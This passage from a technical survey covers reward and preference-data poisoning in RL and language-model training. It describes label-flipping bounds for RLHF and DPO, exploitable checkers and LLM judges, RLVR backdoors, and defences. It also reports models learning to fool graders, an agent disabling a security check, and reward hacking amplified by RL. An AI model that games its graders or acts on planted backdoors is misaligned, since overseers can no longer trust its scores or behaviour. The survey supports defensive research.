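where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and x is the preferred answer's lead. The fraction x / (1 + e^x) never exceeds 0.278, because the model learns less from a choice that it already expects. The attacker therefore needs about 3.6 × λ‖w‖² comparisons. Reward weights twice as large would take four times as many.

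For DPO with an empty dataset, the corresponding number grows with the square of the distance between the target policy's parameters and those of the starting model. If the dataset already contains honest comparisons, the bounds on how many additions are enough rise in proportion to its size. These are upper bounds, so a cleverer attack might need fewer additions, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* takes the rise with dataset size to mean that an attacker must add many.

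Reversing existing labels is harder to analyse, because the attacker can use only the comparisons already in the dataset. Kusaka and colleagues consider a reward model that weights n features computed by a language model. With N comparisons, the fitted weights depend on the labels only through n weighted totals. When N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, and some require fewer reversals than others.

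The paper turns this into a lower bound. Let u be the part of the label changes that affects the n totals. Any attack that produces the same reward model must make changes that add up to at least

(sum of the squares of the entries of u) / (largest entry of u, ignoring sign)

In tests on artificial data, this bound was a quarter to a third of the number of changes estimated to be enough. Starting from RankPoison, Kusaka and colleagues reversed 20–30% fewer labels on HH-RLHF and 8–13% fewer on the smaller PKU-SafeRLHF. They couldn't reduce the number on a dataset with fewer training comparisons than features. Reversing fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

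Adding features makes an attack harder if the features stay fixed. If training can also change the features, as it does in most language models, the minimum effort an attack requires can be much lower. The paper's worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes training happens to settle on the features that suit the attacker. The main results also assume that the attacker can read the whole labelled dataset and adjust the probability of each label continuously, whereas a real annotator can only choose one answer or the other.

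*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a simpler limit for DPO. Let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target policy. It is zero if honest training would produce that policy anyway, and the reversed labels have to cancel it. Each reversal shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals. This assumes that the attacker wants to hit the target exactly.

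The limit can be much higher if the comparisons are varied. With β at 0.1, 100 reversals can shift the gradient by 20 if they all push in the same direction, but by only 2 if they push at right angles to one another. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that their most successful attack worked because the safety dataset was full of repeated answers. The paper's test can sometimes prove that no combination of a given number of reversals can cancel g, which guarantees that no attack of that size exists.

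Pathmanathan and colleagues found in experiments that a smaller β makes the model more vulnerable to poisoning. This is consistent with the formula, which implies that a smaller β protects the model only if g stays the same. In DPO, the part of g that comes from the data also shrinks as β falls, which removes much of the apparent benefit.

The paper's experiments are small. Those on real preference data used at most 401 comparisons, and their targets were built to be reachable by reversing 7 or 10 known labels. The algorithms could recover those labels, but this doesn't show how many labels an attacker would have to reverse to reach a target of their own.

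### RLHF and DPO under the same attack

DPO skips the separate reward model. Since the best RLHF policy follows directly from the reward, the calculation also works backwards, and any policy can be read as the best response to some reward:

R(answer) = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the choices directly. If models were unlimited in flexibility and training were perfect, RLHF and DPO would produce the same policy from the same data, poisoned or not. Any difference in their vulnerability to poisoning must therefore come from the limits of real models and training.

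Theory and experiment suggest different conclusions. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target policy moves further from the starting model. But their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so it is uninformative when the dataset is large. With λ at 1 and the 42,537 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the bound applies only to targets more than about 109 away from the starting model. A shift of that size could multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^109, far more than an attacker would need to change which answer the model gives.

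Pathmanathan and colleagues present DPO as more vulnerable than PPO because they needed to alter only 0.5% of the data, while the earlier attack on PPO needed about 4%. But they chose those comparisons carefully, and with random selection DPO also needed about 4%. Rando and Tramèr had found that a different selection method didn't help against PPO, which is some evidence of a real difference, but neither study tested the same method on both algorithms.

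PPO's greater resistance to poisoning may come from its extra training stage. DPO directly raises the probability of the answers that the poisoned labels favour. With PPO, the reward model must first learn the false preference, and the policy must then produce answers that earn the false reward during its own training. The attacker does not control which answers the policy produces. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that Rando and Tramèr found the reward model itself easy to poison, so some of the poisoning's effect was probably lost when the policy was trained. Wu and colleagues showed that this loss can be small, since they controlled a PPO policy's answer to one prompt by reversing 1% of the labels.

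Alternatives to DPO offered only modest protection in tests by Fu and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B, an attack on helpfulness and harmlessness lowered scores by an average of 30 points with DPO, 29 with a variant designed for noisy labels, and 23 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. Here too, random and deliberate mistakes call for different protection. Wu and colleagues found that several existing filtering and robust-training methods had limited effect on their attacks.

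Developers can reuse the separate reward model to train many policies, so false labels in the preference data may affect all of them, including policies whose developers never handle that data.

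## Programmed checks and model graders in language-model training

When a program can check a model's answers, developers can base rewards on those checks instead of preference labels. These verifiable rewards are now the main hand-designed rewards for language models, especially in mathematics and programming. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left GRPO out of its study of poisoned preference data because training with verifiable rewards has no preference labels to alter. An attacker can still alter the tasks, reference answers or tests, and a checker's result can depend on how the model writes its answer.

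### From a check to a reward

For a mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final answer from the model's response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs unit tests that compare the output of the model's code with the expected output.

GRPO turns each response's reward, 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, into an *advantage* relative to the other responses to the same question:

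advantage = (response's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker rejects one of the right answers because of its formatting, that answer's advantage drops to −0.38, so training discourages it. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

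As with fake clicks, any false reward is off by the full reward range, so the number of rewards an attacker can flip matters more than the size of each perturbation. It also matters whether a trivial change to an answer can flip its reward.

### The data behind the check

People write the checking rule, but the reward also depends on the reference answer or tests that the rule uses. An attacker who changes a single reference answer makes right answers to that question fail and answers that match the false reference pass. This is the largest change possible under the definition of data sensitivity used for learned rewards.

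However, the checker scores every other question correctly, whereas a false label can change how a reward model scores answers that no annotator compared. Training on the checker's false rewards could still affect how the policy answers other questions.

Datasets contain many wrong reference answers even without an attacker. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate of 11% for the solutions in HumanEval, a common programming benchmark. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and had to correct 62%. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

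Zhu and Kang also re-examined the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used to raise a Qwen model's score by 24.1 points, and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. A model trained on only the wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and about the same as one rewarded only for using the required answer format.

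Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average score fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong labels were a model's own mistakes, so these results don't show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing which labels to change.

### Small changes to an answer

Answer-matching programs make most of their mistakes by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers. A checker might fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The problem was worse for harder questions and more capable models.

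Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms the checker was supposed to handle. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the reference as another major cause of wrong rejections.

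These checkers therefore have high input sensitivity, even though people wrote every rule. The argument for hand-designed rewards depended on the reward having only a few numerical inputs, such as the position of a robot's gripper. A mathematics answer is free text, so the rules have to cover all the ways of writing it.

Rejecting right answers slows learning but doesn't directly reward bad behaviour. Models can also learn to avoid these rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

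Unit tests more often make the opposite mistake, because a program can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. A rule can also check the wrong thing. In another study they describe, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker only tested whether they classified the examples correctly. After training, one model skipped the rule and listed the classifications on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

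Reward models are sensitive to the wording and format of answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers after making 28 kinds of changes meant to preserve which answer was better, including paraphrases, typing errors and added irrelevant text. In mathematics, swapping the formats of the two answers cut accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%. The better answer had always used one format in the original benchmark and the worse answer another, so the models had probably learned to rely partly on format.

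The team also trained its own reward model. The table shows how often the model scored the better answer higher (chance is 50%).

| Type of question | Original text | After all kinds of changes | Points lost from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Developers can also ask a language model to judge whether an answer is right. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted responses containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Across several kinds of near-empty response, Gupta and Joshi report average acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. Judges trained to resist these responses accepted almost none of them. When researchers used a vulnerable judge to train a model, 94% of the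 model's outputs became the same empty opening phrase.

These studies measure different things, so their figures can't be used to rank the graders. However, one study cited by Gupta and Joshi compared two graders on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This supports the claim that programmed rewards are harder to exploit when the task is simple answer matching, but not when the reward comes from weak unit tests.

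A more accurate grader isn't always safer. Huang and colleagues raised a model's average score by 2.3 points by letting a language model reconsider answers that the rules had rejected. When they then fine-tuned this judge to be more accurate, the model in training learned to fool it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues likewise warn that a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether training will slow down, stall or collapse. The outcome depends on whether the model can find a pattern that reliably earns a false reward.

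### Poisoned tasks and tests

Researchers have published few attacks on training with verifiable rewards, and apparently none that secretly changes only the reference answers, which would be the closest equivalent to reversing preference labels.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the tasks without altering the checker, which still worked as intended. They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, about 2% of the total. On these tasks, a model lost its reward if it refused a harmful request.

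The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the models' rate of harmful responses rose from 9–25% before training to 60–77% afterwards. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe and as good at the training tasks as models trained on clean data.

The attack worked about equally well on datasets of different sizes when the number of poisoned tasks stayed the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for backdoors planted during earlier training stages. In a large dataset, the poisoned share could therefore be much smaller than 2%. But Guo and colleagues' trigger is a long set of instructions, which a reviewer would notice more easily than a single word. Their method also works only for making a model ignore its safety training.

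Another attack exploits checks that test only the final result. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised training, in which participants generate answers and share them for everyone's models to learn from. The attackers submitted answers that contained unwanted material but had the correct final result, so these earned the full reward. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of a response, so the other participants' models learned the unwanted material along with the solution.

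Attackers supplied a quarter of the answers that participants shared for training. Within about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models were inserting an irrelevant phrase into almost all their mathematics answers. In a separate test, more than half of their programming answers imported a code library that an attacker could control. Most developers generate their own training answers, so they aren't exposed to this attack.

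Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, poisoned the tests for coding agents that score themselves on a benchmark and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. The underlying model doesn't change, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the scores guide improvement much as rewards do. In the main attack, only insecure code could pass the tests. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often led it to switch off a security check in later tasks, although nothing in those tasks required it.

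Many of the researchers' other attempts failed. They ran full experiments on one of the agents for only two of the five security flaws they first considered, and had to modify that agent's internal prompt before the attack succeeded. A poisoned test can teach an agent bad habits, but not reliably.

Sometimes the person who designs the reward is the attacker. *Bait* (2026) considers commercial training services that let customers supply their own tasks and reward functions. A customer can write a function that gives high rewards to harmful responses.

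### How an honest reward strengthened a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor planted earlier, even if nobody alters the tasks, tests or rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai and colleagues, November 2026), poisoned fine-tuning examples taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an attacker's tool. The models did so at most 0.2% of the time before untampered reinforcement learning. Afterwards, they did so 40–98% of the time on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% of the time on new ones.

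The reward depended only on the final answer. Suppose a model answers a hard question four times, getting the right answer from the tool once and failing the other three times. Only the tool's answer is rewarded, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73. On an easy question, all four answers pass, so none gets an advantage. Even without tampering, the reward therefore favours the tool most on questions that the model can't solve alone. Protecting the reward from tampering wouldn't have helped, because consulting the tool was the best way to earn it.

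In many training environments, an agent can earn the full reward even if it reaches the right result by an unacceptable route. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) lists several public environments that compute the reward from how an episode ends, such as the final state of a database or whether the finished code passes its tests.

The change can also be sudden. Qwen3-8B never used the tool in the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but used it almost every time by step 300. A safety test before or early in this stage would probably have missed the problem.

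In another version of the attack, the models learned to consult the tool mainly when a trigger was present. On new prompts with the trigger, Qwen's rate of tool use rose from about 1% to 30%, and Qwen never used the tool without it. Haiku's rate reached 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it.

The attacker could also use the tool's replies to influence what Qwen learned. In one experiment, the replies contained a request to recommend a brand of 3D printer. Qwen earned rewards for answers that contained the recommendation, and its mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% on 103 separate questions about printers. Qwen still favored the brand when it didn't consult the tool. A similar experiment raised the share of insecure code from 6% to 72%. Haiku refused to repeat the advertising, but the attack that made it send users' questions to the tool still worked.

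The attacker needs to poison an earlier training stage and keep the tool reachable throughout reinforcement learning, which would be difficult in practice. The experiments also made the attack easier by giving the tool the correct answer to every training and test question. With a smaller share of poisoned examples, 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not strengthen the backdoor.

Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite effect when they planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Later training on honest preference data, with either PPO or DPO, reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. The two results are compatible because consulting the attacker's tool gained reward, while complying with harmful requests lost it, since honest preference data favours refusing them.

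In the PPO experiments, however, the backdoor returned when Sanderson and colleagues used both poisoned fine-tuning data and reversed preference labels. Neither had much effect alone, so a developer who tests each training stage separately could underestimate the risk.

Reinforcement learning can amplify accidental flaws too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of six models fine-tuned on a dataset in which only 1.2% of examples contained reward hacking. Two began reward hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that a developer with a complete record of training may still be unable to tell how many accepted answers are wrong. To find out, the developer needs an independent check of the answers.

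## Defences and what they guarantee

No published defence stops all reward poisoning. Everitt and colleagues' proof implies that each one must assume some limit on the attacker, such as how many annotators they control or how much they change the rewards in total. Its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds that limit.

### Limits on who can supply rewards

For a hand-designed reward, developers can review every change to the code and keep a clean copy for rechecking past rewards. For downloaded data, they can store a cryptographic hash of the version they inspected. Checking the file against this hash reveals later changes, but not false labels already present in the inspected version.

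Human feedback needs other controls. Wu and colleagues point out that a public safety dataset with about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend hiring many annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and having several people label each comparison so that the majority decides. If developers also record who supplied each label, they can delete all the labels from an annotator they catch cheating.

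Having three people label each comparison and taking the majority vote reduces a dishonest annotator's influence without removing it, and costs three times as much as collecting one label. If 6% of annotators are dishonest and the three are chosen at random, two or more of them are dishonest in only about 1% of comparisons. But honest annotators also make mistakes. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if each independently gave the "right" label 84% of the time. The majority of three such annotators is wrong in about 7% of comparisons. If one of the three is dishonest, this rises to about 30%, because a mistake by either of the others is enough to make the majority wrong.

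Assigning comparisons at random also helps, because the strongest published attacks depend on choosing which labels to reverse.

### Clipping and outlier removal

Clipping defeats attacks that rely on extreme rewards, including some attacks on deep agents, but it doesn't change false rewards within the honest range. In the corridor, it would let through a reward of 0.05 for bumping into the wall, which is enough to make endless bumping the best policy. A check that accepts only −0.1 and 0.9, the two rewards the honest rule gives, would catch this change. No check on values can catch a fake click, because it gives the same reward as a real one.

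Developers can also remove outliers without knowing the range of honest rewards. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards for each action and averages the rest. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tested it on agents that made 500 choices among five options while an attacker altered the rewards on 40% of steps. The paper measures *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. When each algorithm faced an attack designed for it, a standard bandit algorithm called UCB had a regret of 88.1, and a version with trimmed means had 82.5. Without an attack, both had a regret of about 16.

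The trimmed mean is unreliable when many rewards are false. Suppose an attacker lowers 40% of the rewards for the best option. To remove them, the agent has to discard the lowest 40% of rewards, and it then discards the highest 40% as well. Only the lowest third of the honest rewards remains, so the option still looks worse than it is.

### Inferring the true rewards from the attack

Some attackers leave a recognisable pattern. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who makes the smallest overall change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. This attacker never pushes an action down further than necessary, so every alternative they had to push down ends up behind the target by exactly that margin.

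Suppose readers' honest ratings average 0.6 for article A and 0.4 for article B, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A's average to 0.45 and raises B's to 0.55. An agent that knows the margin can infer that the true averages are 0.45 + α for A and 0.55 − α for B, where α is unknown but not negative.

The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Always choosing B could turn out very badly if α is large, while choosing each article half the time earns 0.5 whatever α is. Under the true rewards, the attacker's target earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6, so the defence recovers half the loss.

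In tasks with many states, the same reasoning gives a linear program that standard software can solve. The resulting policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the agent can calculate a guaranteed minimum for its true score without knowing the true rewards.

Another bound compares the defence with having none. Let L be the true loss from following the attacker's target, M the amount by which the defence policy scores below the target under the poisoned rewards, and ε the margin. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defence policy's true loss is at most the larger of M and

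½ × (L + ε) + M − ε

For the two articles, L is 0.2, M is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the agent's loss. The factor of ½ increases as actions have more influence on later states. In some tasks no such bound exists, and the defence can do worse than the attacker's target.

Banihashem and colleagues tried the method on a chain of four states where the best policy scored 0.34 and the attacker's target policy scored −0.42. The defence policy scored 0.03, recovering about 60% of the difference.

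The agent needs only an upper limit on the margin, not its exact value. If the limit is too low, the agent trusts the poisoned rewards and adopts the attacker's target, so the defence achieves nothing. If the limit is too high, the agent may distrust honest rewards. If the honest ratings had been 0.45 and 0.55, splitting its choices would have lowered the agent's average rating by 0.05 for no benefit. A strategic attacker could also choose a margin above the limit. This requires larger changes to the rewards, but in the example a margin of 0.12 increases them only from 0.15 to 0.16.

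The guarantee fails if the attacker doesn't minimise the change. If the attacker lowers an action's reward more than necessary, the action trails the target by more than the margin, and the agent accepts the low reward as genuine. The agent also missed some altered actions when Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, because those actions no longer trailed the target by exactly the margin. Accepting approximate matches helped, but without noise it could lead the agent to suspect actions the attacker hadn't altered. The method also requires a task small enough to list every state, and an agent that knows where each action leads.

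### Learning despite limited corruption

Other algorithms assume only that the total corruption is limited, whatever the attacker's aim, and the reward they lose grows with that total. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) began this work for tasks with many steps. Many standard algorithms explore by being optimistic about actions with little data. The paper comb  ines this optimism with action elimination, which rules out actions as evidence against them builds up.

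In their analysis, the loss depended on the number of corrupted episodes, however small the changes were. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this count with the size of the changes. They also showed that corruption can add to the loss instead of multiplying it. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then achieved the best possible worst-case bound without knowing the amount of corruption in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over T episodes is at most

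min(1/gap, √T) + C

where C is the total corruption and the gap is the difference in reward between the best policy and the second best.

Suppose training lasts a million episodes (T) and the attacker changes the reward by 1 in 1% of them, for a total corruption (C) of 10,000. The square root of T is only 1,000, so nearly all of the possible loss comes from C. If the attacker continues at the same rate, the bound on the loss per episode never falls below 0.01, however long training lasts.

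Larger tasks are harder to protect. For linear Markov decision processes, Wei and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret is at most √((1 + C)T), or about 100,000 in this example. Another algorithm lowers the bound to about 11,000 but needs far more computation.

These guarantees are compatible with the attack by Rangi and colleagues, which enforces any target policy with total changes that grow roughly with √T, because the two lines of work count corruption differently. Rangi and colleagues add up only the changes that reach the agent. C usually includes the largest change the attacker has ready for any action, even if the agent doesn't take that action. An attacker who is always ready to penalise departures from the target policy therefore corrupts every episode, and C grows as fast as T. As a result, an attack that is small by Rangi and colleagues' measure can have a C too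 large for the guarantee to be useful.

Few developers could use these algorithms today. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* excluded several of them from its comparison because they had no practical implementation.

### Certified policies for stored data

For an agent that learns from a fixed log, a developer can sometimes prove that an attack of a given size wouldn't have changed a decision. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do this. It divides the recordings in the log into groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each recording's content, trains a separate policy on each group, and has the policies vote on every action.

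COPA divides the training recordings into groups, trains one policy on each group, and has the policies vote on each action. A false recording can therefore corrupt only the policy trained on its group. Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for a car to brake. Each corrupted policy can reduce the margin of 20 by at most 2, so the car still brakes if an attacker corrupts 9 or fewer. Replacing a recording can corrupt two policies, because one group loses the original and another can gain the substitute, so the guarantee covers four replacements. When votes are close, COPA can also count votes from the preceding moments, since the right action often stays the same for a while.

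*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method based on *differential privacy*, adding random noise during training to limit how much any one recording can influence the result. The table shows the results for two Atari games and one learning algorithm. The last column gives the number of recordings an attacker could alter without changing the agent's action, averaged over the steps of a game.

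| Game and training method | Average score without an attack | Recordings an attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary training | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, ordinary training | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
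| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

This protection lowers the agent's score even if nobody attacks. In Breakout, the high-noise version loses 30% of its score, and its guarantee covers about 17 of the 3,648 recordings.

Liu and colleagues also guarantee a minimum for the policy's expected score. In Freeway, that score falls by no more than half even if an attacker alters 7.17% of the recordings. They give COPA's equivalent as 0.008%, but COPA certifies the reward from particular runs rather than the expected score. Those runs had to be limited to 400 steps because the calculation grows exponentially with length.

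These guarantees cover any change to a recording, including its rewards, but they limit how many recordings can be altered, so an attacker who changed one reward in every recording would exceed them. When Liu and colleagues counted individual steps instead, the high-noise version in Freeway tolerated an average of 160 altered steps out of 2 million, also 0.008%. Xu and colleagues' attack on stored logs had a budget equivalent to reversing 30% of the rewards, far more than either guarantee covers.

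### Learners that face adaptive attacks

False rewards can mislead an in-context learner even after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trained such a model against simulated attackers that were learning to mislead it. In the test with five options, its regret under attack was 24.2, compared with 59.4 for the same model without this training and 82.5 for an algorithm that uses trimmed means. Without an attack, its regret was 13.0, slightly worse than the 11.5 of the model without this training.

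That training used attackers who always made the same change to a given option's reward. In a longer experiment, a model trained this way had a regret of 22.8 against such attackers but 88.1 against adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret against them to 37.1, but the regret with no attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3. Results varied widely between runs.

The method also worked in a small grid world, where the protected model earned 242 under an attack designed for it, compared with 144 for the unprotected model under an attack designed for that model. Training requires unpoisoned environments and correct actions to imitate. Replacing 30% of the correct actions with second-best ones in the five-option task raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The paper does not prove that the defence would hold against an attacker unlike those in its experiments.

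*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the harm from adaptive attacks. The learner updates its model after each new data point, and each point has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who can see everything the learner has done so far. The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process in which the state is the learner's current model, the action is the next false data point and the reward is the harm done. A standard result from optimisation gives an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average reward.

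The limit applies to any attack strategy, as long as the false data points stay within a permitted set. But Bose and colleagues could calculate it only for simple tasks, such as estimating an average or classifying data with a weighted sum. They used it to choose settings such as the learning rate, balancing ordinary performance against performance under the worst possible attack.

They also tested the method on a reward model, using HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A pretrained language model called BERT turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. With poorly chosen settings, the reward model was vulnerable according to both the calculated limit and actual attacks. Using the limit to choose the settings made it more robust. The guarantee covers the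 reward model's errors, not the behaviour of a policy trained on it. It also doesn't cover the large neural networks that developers now use as reward models, because training changes their features as well as their weights.

### Filtering preference data

Wu and colleagues attacked a chatbot reward model by reversing only 0.3% of the labels, and tested existing defences against the attack. Some removed comparisons that looked statistically unusual. One trained a first model, removed the comparisons it fitted worst, and trained again. Another, called ALIBI, added random noise to the labels and then corrected for it.

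No defence tested on the chatbot data made a significant difference, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. ALIBI did best elsewhere. On product reviews with 10% of labels reversed, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks promoting an item and about 40% for those demoting one. It also helped in two of the three robot tasks, but attacks that reversed 10% of labels remained fairly successful against every defence.

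These filters flag labels that stand out, but a reversed label can look like an unusual opinion. In the chatbot dataset, an attacker can also reverse all the labels in a cluster of near-identical comparisons. The false labels then agree with one another, and a flexible model can fit them as closely as honest ones.

*SAFER* (2025) lists newer filters for preference data, including COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM. They address poor data quality in general rather than deliberately reversed labels.

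*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence for a simple type of policy trained with DPO. For this type, a developer can calculate in advance how far reversing each label would shift the training gradient. If at most K labels are false, the developer removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts, without trying to identify which labels are false. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight.

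The test used 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them with reversed labels, and measured how far each policy was from one trained with DPO on honest labels, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker chose the labels whose reversal had the largest possible effect, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for full removal. This attack is the best case for the defence, because the developer removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker reversed. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 48,000 comparisons.

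The defence helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular policy. With a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point, ordinary DPO ended up 0.130 away, and adding full removal reduced this to 0.118. When attackers reversed fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than it prevented.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the gradient, but the guarantee fails if the developer underestimates K. Their formulas also imply that the limit a developer can calculate in advance is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO, because it includes the effect of discarding honest data. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

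### Rewards with larger action gaps

A designer can also make the task itself harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest larger action gaps, which raise the safety threshold Δ1. Below this threshold, a Q-learning agent eventually recovers from any attack. But two Q-values can differ by at most the reward range divided by 1 − γ, so Δ1 can never exceed half the reward range. Larger gaps therefore cannot guarantee recovery from full-range changes such as fake clicks.

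Larger gaps between policies help corruption-robust learners in a similarly limited way. In Wei and colleagues' bound, they reduce the loss that would occur even without an attack but leave C unchanged.

Designers can rarely calculate the gaps before training, because the gaps depend on Q-values that the agent has not yet learned. We can calculate them for a corridor with five squares, but not for a robot with a camera. A single tie between the two best actions, as in the open grid, also reduces Δ1 to zero.

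A designer could first train an agent and calculate the gaps from its estimated Q-values, but only if the rewards in that run had not been poisoned. With γ at 0.99, an attacker who changed each reward by up to 0.01 could shift each Q-value by up to 1 and each gap by up to 2.

Widening the gaps can also change what the agent learns. A larger penalty for each move increased the margin in the corridor, but the same penalty might teach a delivery robot to take dangerous shortcuts. The two changes that always preserve the best policy don't help, because scaling the rewards widens the gaps only in proportion to the reward range, and potential-based shaping doesn't widen them at all. To widen them in any other way, a designer has to know the task well enough to be sure the best policy will stay the same.
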